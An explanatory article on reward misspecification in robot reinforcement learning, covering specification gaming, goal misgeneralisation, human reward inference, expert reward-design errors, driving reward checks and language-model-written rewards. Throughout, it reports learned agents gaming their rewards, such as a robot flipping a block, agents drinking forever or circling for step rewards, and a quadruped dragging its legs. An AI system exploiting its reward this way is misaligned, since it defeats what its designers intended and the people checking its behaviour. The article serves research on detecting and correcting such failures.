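# Reward misspecification in robots: how people can see what a robot has learned and correct it

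## What it means for a robot's reward to be wrong

Reward misspecification is an error in the goal that people set for a machine that learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such machines, a robot's designer writes a reward function instead of programming each movement. The reward function is a rule that gives the robot a number for each step, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the sum of these numbers large. If the rule omits something the designer cares about, or gives it the wrong weight, the algorithm can find behaviour that scores as high as possible but is still wrong. This is a problem for human-robot interaction as much as for machine learning, because a person has to notice the bad behaviour, trace it to the rule and change the rule.

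### An arm, a cup and a laptop

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) deliberately started a robotic arm off with a wrong objective for carrying a cup beside a person. In one task the arm carried the cup over a laptop, in another it let the cup tilt, and in a third it lifted the cup so high above the table that a slip could have broken it. Ten participants then had to push the arm towards the behaviour the researchers had shown them.

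The arm's *state* is its position and velocity at one moment, and its *action* is the torque it applies at its joints. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. One run produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the tilt of the cup or its distance from the laptop. Apart from a separate charge for the person's effort, Bajcsy and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which makes it a *linear* reward:

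$$r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is the weight that the designer puts on it. Training tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole run:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In an example from *Q-Learning Lab*, a classroom tool (Jueng, 2026), an agent on a five-by-five grid loses 0.1 on each of seven steps and gains 10 on the eighth, when it reaches the goal. Without discounting, the return is 9.3. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the 10 shrinks to 6.98, the step penalties total 0.60, and the return is 6.38.

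A feature can be in the reward function but have too little weight to change the best policy. As an invented example, suppose the direct path in the laptop task takes 8 steps, 3 of them above the laptop, and a detour that stays clear of the laptop takes 12. The designer gives a reward of 10 for arrival and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Without discounting, the direct path returns 9.2 and the detour 8.8, so the best policy carries the cup over the laptop. To prevent this, the designer adds a penalty of 0.1 for each step above the laptop, but the direct path still returns 8.9. The detour has the higher return only once the added penalty exceeds about 0.13 per step. At a penalty of 1, the direct path's return drops to 6.2.

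### Judging a reward by its best policy

A reward function is misspecified when its best policy is not what the designer intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses this using the true reward $R^*$, which nobody can access directly, and the proxy $\hat{R}$ that the designer wrote. The problem is a policy that maximises the return under $\hat{R}$ but does poorly under $R^*$.

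Since $R^*$ is not available, designers instead use a *task metric*, a measure of the success they care about, such as whether the cup arrived without crossing the laptop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging such metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone collects reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously, a problem that a designer who watched only the reward would miss.

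*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a well-known case of a block-stacking robot. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the robot for the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, because the learning algorithm worked correctly. A fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

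They also note that a weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong reward, whereas a strong one may find it quickly. A reward function that produced good behaviour last year can therefore fail after the training algorithm is upgraded, even though the reward itself is unchanged. Such failures remain common. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour across machine learning, 16 of them new and from the scientists themselves. Many involve a gap between the reward and the intent. They illustrate this gap with a hypothetical household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

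### Bad behaviour with other causes

Sometimes the reward is fine but training didn't find the best policy. Jueng's grid has two pits, which by default give a reward of −10 and end the run. When students change this value to +5, the trained agent dives into the pits, even though the best policy is still to walk to the goal. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, so falling into it returns about 4.0 at $\gamma = 0.95$, against 6.38 for walking to the goal. The agent has explored too little to learn this. At +20 the pit returns about 16.9, so the best policy is to head for it. An observer sees the same dive in both cases, but more exploration would fix it only at +5, since at +20 the reward has to change.

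The +5 case is also a reason to define misspecification by the best policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as the written reward greatly exceeding the true one in any single state and action. If the original penalty of 10 expresses the true reward, the edited reward for the pit is 15 points too high. That definition would count this as reward hacking, even though an optimal agent that starts from the usual corner never collects those points.

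Jueng can tell the two cases apart because the best policy is easy to calculate exactly for 25 cells. Nobody can do that for a real arm moving through continuous space. A cruder check is to take a good trajectory, perhaps one that a person guided by hand, and compare its score under the written reward with the score of what the robot does. If the robot's bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the good trajectory scores higher, training has failed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, although the reward may be wrong as well.

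Other bad behaviour comes from choices that the reward leaves open. Suppose the designer of the cup task sets no penalty for steps and does not discount. Both paths then return 10, so both are optimal, and which one the arm takes depends on chance in training. If the designer adds a discount factor of 0.95, the direct path returns 6.98 and the detour 5.69. The best policy now crosses the laptop, so the reward is misspecified because the designer never thought about laptops. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies this kind of under-specification as a frequent source of wrong goals.

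A policy can also generalise badly from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. In a maze variant, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had been consistent with either colour or shape as the goal.

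In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this failure from specification gaming because the specification is correct. This distinction depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, so by their definition a coin that never moves during training is also a specification error. Counting only the reward as the specification is more useful for repair, because rewriting a correct reward would not have fixed the CoinRun agent. A robot can also have both faults at once.

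### Inferring the reward a person has in mind

Correcting a wrong reward takes evidence about the right one. Most of it comes from what people do: they demonstrate a movement, push the arm, or say which of two runs was better. *Bayes' rule* turns such evidence into probabilities. For candidate weights $w$ and an observed choice $c$,

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(c \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

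$P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability of those weights before the choice, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, their probability afterwards. The remaining term, $P(c \mid w)$, calls for a model of how people choose. A model in which people always pick the best option is too brittle, because a single slip by the person would drive the probability of the true weights to zero. Researchers therefore often assume *noisily rational choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people pick better options more often. For options A and B with returns $R(A)$ and $R(B)$,

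$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, the probability that they choose the better option approaches 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the same logistic form as the standard one for learning from pairwise preferences between language model outputs.

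In the two-path example, with a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, the person either minds the path going above the laptop, with a penalty of 1 for each step above it, or does not mind. If she minds, the total reward is 8.8 for the detour and 6.2 for the other path, so with $\beta = 1$ she picks the detour with probability 0.93. If she does not mind, the rewards are 8.8 and 9.2, and she picks the detour with probability 0.40. Starting from even odds, if she picks the detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she minds to 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.40), or 0.70. If she picks it again, the probability rises to 0.84.

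If the designer had set $\beta$ to 5, the probability after one choice would have been 0.89, which is too high if the person is careless. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the person's own behaviour helps.

The exponential form has a justification beyond convenience. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan derive the Boltzmann distribution by assuming only that a person settles for options that are good enough on average. The larger the shortfall she will tolerate, the lower $\beta$ is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that other noisy models are just as plausible, such as a random-utility model, in which the value of each option is randomly disturbed and the person picks the largest. It also calls for richer accounts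 of human limits. The objection is strong when errors are systematic, because more observations will not average out the mistake of a person who always forgets the laptop. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* partly answers it, finding that a noisily rational model with a fitted $\beta$ approximated many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this reasoning to whole demonstrations, inferring the reward that would explain the behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the classical form, which treats the demonstrator as perfect. Bayesian versions treat each demonstration as evidence and keep a posterior over the candidate rewards. Two limits apply however good the demonstrations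 are. First, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A person who takes the detour every time gives nearly the same support to a laptop penalty of 5 as to one of 50. Second, Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidates that the designer listed, so if the person cares about a feature that none of them contains, the posterior will settle on a wrong reward.

### Comparing two rankings

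A designer can also test a reward function without inferring a new one, by asking whether it ranks trajectories as a person does. *Kendall's rank correlation* measures the agreement between two rankings by going through the items pair by pair. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) built a score for reward functions on it, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula, in the version that allows for ties:

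$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means full disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks four runs of the arm, from best to worst: the detour, the direct path, a run that stalls over bare table after 20 steps, and one that stalls over the laptop after 20 steps. The original reward, which has no laptop penalty, gives them 8.8, 9.2, −2 and −2. Of the six pairs, the reward puts four in the same order as the person, reverses one and ties one, so $\tau_b = 3/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.55.

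The coefficient gives every pair of runs the same weight, but the best policy depends on the top of the ranking. If two rankings of ten runs differ only in the order of the top two, the score is 0.96, but the robot still carries the cup over the laptop.

### Booth's programme

*Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* (Booth, 2023), a short Human-Robot Interaction conference paper, brings work of this kind into one research programme. Booth's premise is that alignment, the match between people's goals and a robot's behaviour, comes from iterative design and ample testing. The first version of a reward therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as someone keeps checking how the robot behaves.

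In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan observe that researchers tend to pretend the designer specifies the reward exactly and never changes it. In practice, the designer picks a reward, eventually runs into an unusual environment where it fails, and revises it. But if no test puts a laptop on the table, a policy that crosses over laptops will pass every test. Iteration helps only to the extent that the tests cover the situations that matter and the person watching understands what she sees.

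Booth's MIT thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), divides the work of alignment into four activities. To *specify* is to write down what the robot should do. Booth studied how experts write reward functions and found that they often make errors, even in a trivial setting. In a February 2024 talk, *Building Human-AI Alignment*, she also treated non-experts' preferences as a form of specification. To *inspect* is to find out what the robot has learned, and she developed Bayesian methods that search for situations where it behaves in a particular way. To *model* is to form a conceptual model, an idea of how the robot behaves that lets a person predict what it will do next. Here she drew on theories of human learning from cognitive science. To *revise* is to change the specification based on what the person learned from the other three activities.

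The thesis only speculates about revision. The 2023 paper left open how to combine the components so that people design better specifications over several rounds, and how a robot could infer what a person meant from a specification that contains mistakes. Booth, who joined the faculty of Brown University in 2025, has since received National Science Foundation funding for a project centred on the second question. According to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026), the project will build probabilistic models of the systematic errors people make when they state goals, combine preferences and demonstrations with explanations and gestures, and learn several reward models where people want different things.

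## How people write reward functions and where they go wrong

People usually write a reward function by guessing one, training a policy on it, watching the result and adjusting the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how this process affects the resulting rewards. Of the 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning they surveyed, 92% said that they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. People work this way because a reward that matches the task exactly is often *sparse*. It gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so a robot that has never succeeded receives only zeros and learns nothing from them. Designers therefore write a *dense* reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, and tune it by hand.

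### A gridworld with a known right answer

Their test bed was Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world adapted from one that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2009. An agent moves on a grid of 4×4 or 6×6 cells, some of them separated by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps it can move one cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent goes to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise.

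The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define it. Booth and colleagues list them in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. Written as a reward, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

As with Jueng's grid, the world is small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy under any reward someone writes. They can then check whether that policy feeds the agent as well as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Any failure therefore comes from the reward and the discount factor chosen with it, not from the training.

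### Thirty experts and one hour

Thirty people from four US research universities each spent an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings, talking aloud as they worked. They were 17 PhD students, one postdoctoral scholar, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Participants qualified as experts if they had passed a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

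Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid in the hardest layout, which put the food and water in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy failed there, although the task was to write one that worked in every layout. The simulator moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, so a participant who trained only a few may never have seen the hardest layout.

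Almost all the experts (97%) rewarded or punished something besides the metric, though they didn't need to, because every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. In the transcripts, most experts (83%) ranked the four states by how good each one seemed and gave the better states higher numbers. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run, although the training algorithm maximises that total. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

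### What participant P25's reward pays for

Participant P25 submitted the reward values [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, include the participant's reasoning. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. P25 thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, so those states get 0.3 and −0.35. This ranking is defensible for single moments, because an agent that isn't thirsty can at least go and eat.

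Now suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4×4 grid. An agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step is hungry but not thirsty. It earns 0.3 per step but scores zero on the task metric. If it goes for food, the walk there earns 9 × 0.3, or 2.7. The agent takes ten steps on average to become thirsty, so assume it doesn't become thirsty during the walk and then eats for ten steps before it does, which earns 10. It is hungry again as soon as it leaves the food, so it is both hungry and thirsty on the nine steps back, which earn −9. The whole trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, which is less than half of what drinking earns.

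This rough sum still overstates the trip's value, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is $0.9^9$, or 0.39. If the agent does get thirsty, it has to turn round without having eaten and loses 1 for each step back. The table includes those failed trips in its figures for P25's reward, another participant's reward (P23's) and the task metric.

| Reward | Food 9 steps away: drink forever | Food 9 steps away: fetch food | Food 3 steps away: drink forever | Food 3 steps away: fetch food |
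|---|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Task metric: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.53 |

These are average rewards per step over a long run, ignoring discounting and the 200-step limit. They are based on the assumptions that the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty and that a drink prevents thirst for that one step. If the agent could also get thirsty while drinking, P25's agent would earn 0.17 per step at the water instead of 0.30, which is still more than it earns by fetching food from nine steps away. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policies without these simplifications, and the results they report agree with these estimates. P25's best policy is to drink indefinitely, and P23's reward works with adjacent corners but not opposite ones.

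Replacing the 0.3 in P25's reward with 0 would not have fixed it. Drinking forever would then earn nothing, but fetching food from nine steps away would lose an average of about 0.20 per step, because the agent loses 1 for every thirsty step on the way back. P5 noticed this problem in their own reward while working. P23 noticed the other part of the problem, warning aloud that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water and collect it. Yet P23's own reward gives 0.5 for that state. P23 knew that rewards accumulate, but would also have had to add them up for the far layout to avoid the mistake.

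P23's reward is right in some layouts and wrong in others. Booth and colleagues see rewards like this as support for inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of what its author wanted. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* later tested its alignment score in the same gridworld.

### When shaping changes the best policy

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate steps to make learning faster. P25's 0.3 for not being thirsty is a case of it, and it did harm because the agent could collect it again and again without ever eating. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, is

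$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting, the agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount when it falls back. Over a run of $T$ steps the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The same holds if the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials stay within bounds. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and the best policy stays the best.

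In Hungry Thirsty, a designer could set the potential to 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and to 0 when it is. Without discounting, the agent then gets +1 for a drink that ends its thirst, −1 for becoming thirsty, and nothing for drinking when it isn't thirsty. It still gets an early hint that water is useful, but it can't build up reward by drinking repeatedly, because the +1 and −1 cancel. Since a run stops after 200 steps, the designer would also have to set the final potential to 0. Otherwise the agent would gain a little by finishing the run without thirst.

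Knox notes that people often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, one of which is a *tabular* setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every state. A neural network generalises between states, so it doesn't meet this assumption. Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward, and few rewards that people write in practice are potential-based. Wang and colleagues point out that even a one-time bonus, say for picking up a key, can change which run scores highest, and that a bonus given on every step is worse because prolonging a run can then score higher than finishing the task.

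Knox advises writing the true reward first, without hints, and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot the two returns side by side during training. If the shaped return climbs while the true one stays flat, the agent is collecting reward from the hints without getting better at the task. Knox also lists the option of gradually removing the shaping during training, so that the agent finishes by learning from the true reward alone.

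### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward can have the right best policy and still be a poor one to learn from. It can also work well with one algorithm and badly with another. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* when it looks better than an alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but does worse across the wider range of settings. If $M$ is the task metric, $D_1$ the tested settings and $D$ the wider range, then $r_1$ is overfit when some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

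$$E_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > E_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad\text{and}\quad E_{D}[M \mid r_1] < E_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

To find out how much the setting matters, they built rewards from nine possible values between −1 and 1, threw out those that obviously favour staying at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training, changed one setting, and ranked them again.

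The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a Kendall's rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.12 for three discount factors and 0.11 for two learning rates. A separate test compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards that the experts had written. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth pair, PPO and A2C, had a correlation of 0.25, and both did best with the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with DDQN fed for a total of 232,055 training steps, while those trained with A2C fed for 107.

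Some of this disagreement has causes other than overfitting. A lower discount factor can change the best policy. At 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.2% of its value, so an agent at the water has almost no reason to go for distant food. Chance differences between training runs also lower any correlation, and training ten agents per reward doesn't average them out completely. Comparing learning rates avoids the first problem, because the learning rate doesn't change the best policy. As for chance, the researchers retrained the most extreme cases many more times, up to 1,000, and the differences held.

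The experts also overfitted, by a looser test. Booth and colleagues took the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. They then trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the submitted one under at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

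The 68% figure is less firm than it sounds. An expert was counted if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by an average of 4 steps out of 200 over 5,000 training runs, and it only had to do so with one of three algorithms. The researchers also excluded the algorithm and settings each expert had used, so they didn't check whether the submitted reward was better there, as their own definition requires. The figure shows that experts often discarded a reward that would have worked better for someone else, but not that they did so because they had tuned to their own algorithm.

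Overfitting also matters for research on algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with its new component switched on, then switches the component off and sees performance drop, the tuning alone may explain the drop. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the algorithm.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

All of these percentages come from one toy world with a known metric and from people who had an hour, so they are not failure rates for robot rewards in general. Real tasks have more ways to go wrong, though professionals also have more time to notice mistakes. The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over than the rates, and real research projects provide evidence that they do. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies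 by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. It applied eight sanity checks to the rewards.

| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy survives | 13 of 19 papers shaped; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
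| Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward the other | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes the reward accepts in exchange for successful drives | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager causes |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case; one car stuck to the centre of the track |
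| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term in the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, end of a run or length of a step | 9 of 10 papers |

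Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. The last four are warnings.

Checking a reward's preference order takes only addition. An example in Knox's slides gives 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that drives for four steps and then crashes returns +3, and a car that never leaves its parking space returns 0. The reward therefore ranks crashing above staying parked, whatever algorithm learns from it. Among the published rewards that failed this check, one from 2019 by Min and colleagues gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed outweigh the penalty for a crash. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting. Discounting would usually make the problem worse, because the crash penalty comes last and shrinks the most.

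Two rewards passed, and the check on risk tolerance caught both. It asks how likely success has to be before driving is worth as much as staying parked. That probability, $p$, solves

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of the two, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, gives 1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Without the small charge per step, the equation becomes $0 = p - 10(1-p)$, so $p$ is 10/11. A policy that crashes on fewer than one crossing in eleven then scores better than a car that stays put. Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. (One of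 the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

Designers keep the crash penalty low because the car crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash carries a large penalty, the best thing the car can learn is not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but don't think it justifies misstating the task. A designer can instead start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The second option is a temporary form of shaping, so the final reward still describes the task correctly.

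The shaping they found was similar to that in Hungry Thirsty. Reward functions in the papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, or not changing lanes. Each of these usually goes with good driving, but a car penalized for changing lanes has a reason not to move over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues' general rule is to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

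The checks are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A reward may correctly rank an obvious pair of drives, such as crashing and standing still, but fail on a pair that nobody has tried. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating driving rewards, and judged some of the checks impractical to do by hand because driving is so complex. It called for automatic validation, perhaps starting from programs that generate critical driving scenarios.

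### Language models as reward writers

Much of the recent work uses a language model to automate the cycle of guessing a reward function, training on it and adjusting it. The best-known system, Eureka, gives the model the source code of a simulated environment and asks for several reward functions in Python. It trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and shows the model how each term of the reward changed during training so that the model can write a better batch. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments and 10 robot bodies. It also mentions that writing a reward as code has the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the robot was asked to optimise. The method is still in use. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) has a small Eureka-style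 search as one of its baselines, with GPT-6 Astra in place of the original GPT-4.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, point out that Eureka still needs a person to supply the metric by which it picks the best candidate reward function. Their own system has language models derive the metric from a written description of the task. That saves work, but a misunderstanding of the description can affect both the reward and the metric that is supposed to reveal the mistake.

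They also found that the average candidate fails, so a designer needs many runs to get a good one. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Eureka wrote a batch of eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

Language models make some of the same mistakes as the experts. Wang and colleagues had one write rewards for a gridworld in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it learned to collect this reward by walking in circles, and it reached the goal in about 5% of runs. The researchers call this *reward flooding*. P25's reward function had the same fault: on every step, the agent could earn a small reward for something that was only a means to the goal. On the key-and-door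 task, reward functions the model wrote in a single attempt still helped on average, raising success from 2.3% to 58.3%. On another task, where the agent had to get past lava, they lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

Success on the key-and-door task reached 97.6% when the model could revise its reward using a list of common failures and a diagnosis of its last attempt. When it received only the success rate and the average reward, success was 68.6%, and on a harder task with a corridor, success fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. The list seems to account for much of the benefit, since success on the corridor task was 70.7% with the list but no diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also gave the list to the single-attempt version and compared it with the revising version on three language models. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A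 warning about known mistakes may therefore help about as much as several rounds of revision, at least in gridworlds like these.

More elaborate search hasn't reliably helped either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran six published methods on four sets of simulated robot tasks with equal training budgets. It then tested 30 individual design choices, such as how to summarise feedback or how many earlier attempts to show the model. Only four, all simple, clearly improved results. Gains shrank with further rounds, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the weights. The driving researchers had told Knox and colleagues that they worked in much the same way.

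A high score is also weak evidence that the robot does what its user asked. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but earns a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. Their system shows videos of each trained policy to a model that describes what looks wrong, and it keeps a record of every earlier reward function and its result. On three unusual gaits, the full system matched the requested pattern of footfalls with an average accuracy of 51%. Accuracy fell to 11% without the record, and to 2% without both the record and the videos. The researchers repeated only the final evaluation, not the whole search, so part of these differences may be due to chance. One policy, trained to trot in simulation, kept its diagonal rhythm on a physical Unitree Go2 robot.

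Judging from video can also be unreliable. In the same study, a panel of vision-language models gave one competing method 3.94 out of 5 for its trot, but its score in the simulator, which combined survival, speed, footfalls and smoothness, was 0%. Such measurements don't fully capture what people prefer either. For an ant-like robot that had to crawl sideways like a crab, people preferred the new system's policy to its competitors' policies taken together, although one competitor had matched the footfall pattern more accurately.

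*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a similar gap in tasks where robots assist patients. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained policies. Their judgement of whether a task was complete agreed well with the benchmark for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for patient care (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Two raters from the research team are a very small sample, but there was little doubt about the oddest behaviour. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

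The researchers wrote two humanoid policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the learning algorithm was not to blame for the humanoids' behavior. Booth and colleagues could say for certain which rewards were wrong because Hungry Thirsty has a metric that captures the whole task. The humanoid benchmark has no such standard, since a robot can satisfy its official reward without walking. For systems that judge by video, the researchers recommend also giving the judge quantities that video doesn't show well, such as the robot's velocity when the task is about speed.

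## Finding situations that expose what a robot has learned

People usually check a trained robot by running it many times and reporting how often it succeeds, but a success rate can fail to reveal a misspecified reward. Suppose the arm with the cup works in kitchens where 5% of tables have a laptop. The probability that twenty random test runs include no laptop is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. Even if a run does include a laptop, carrying the cup over it counts as a success if the designer only measures whether the cup arrived.

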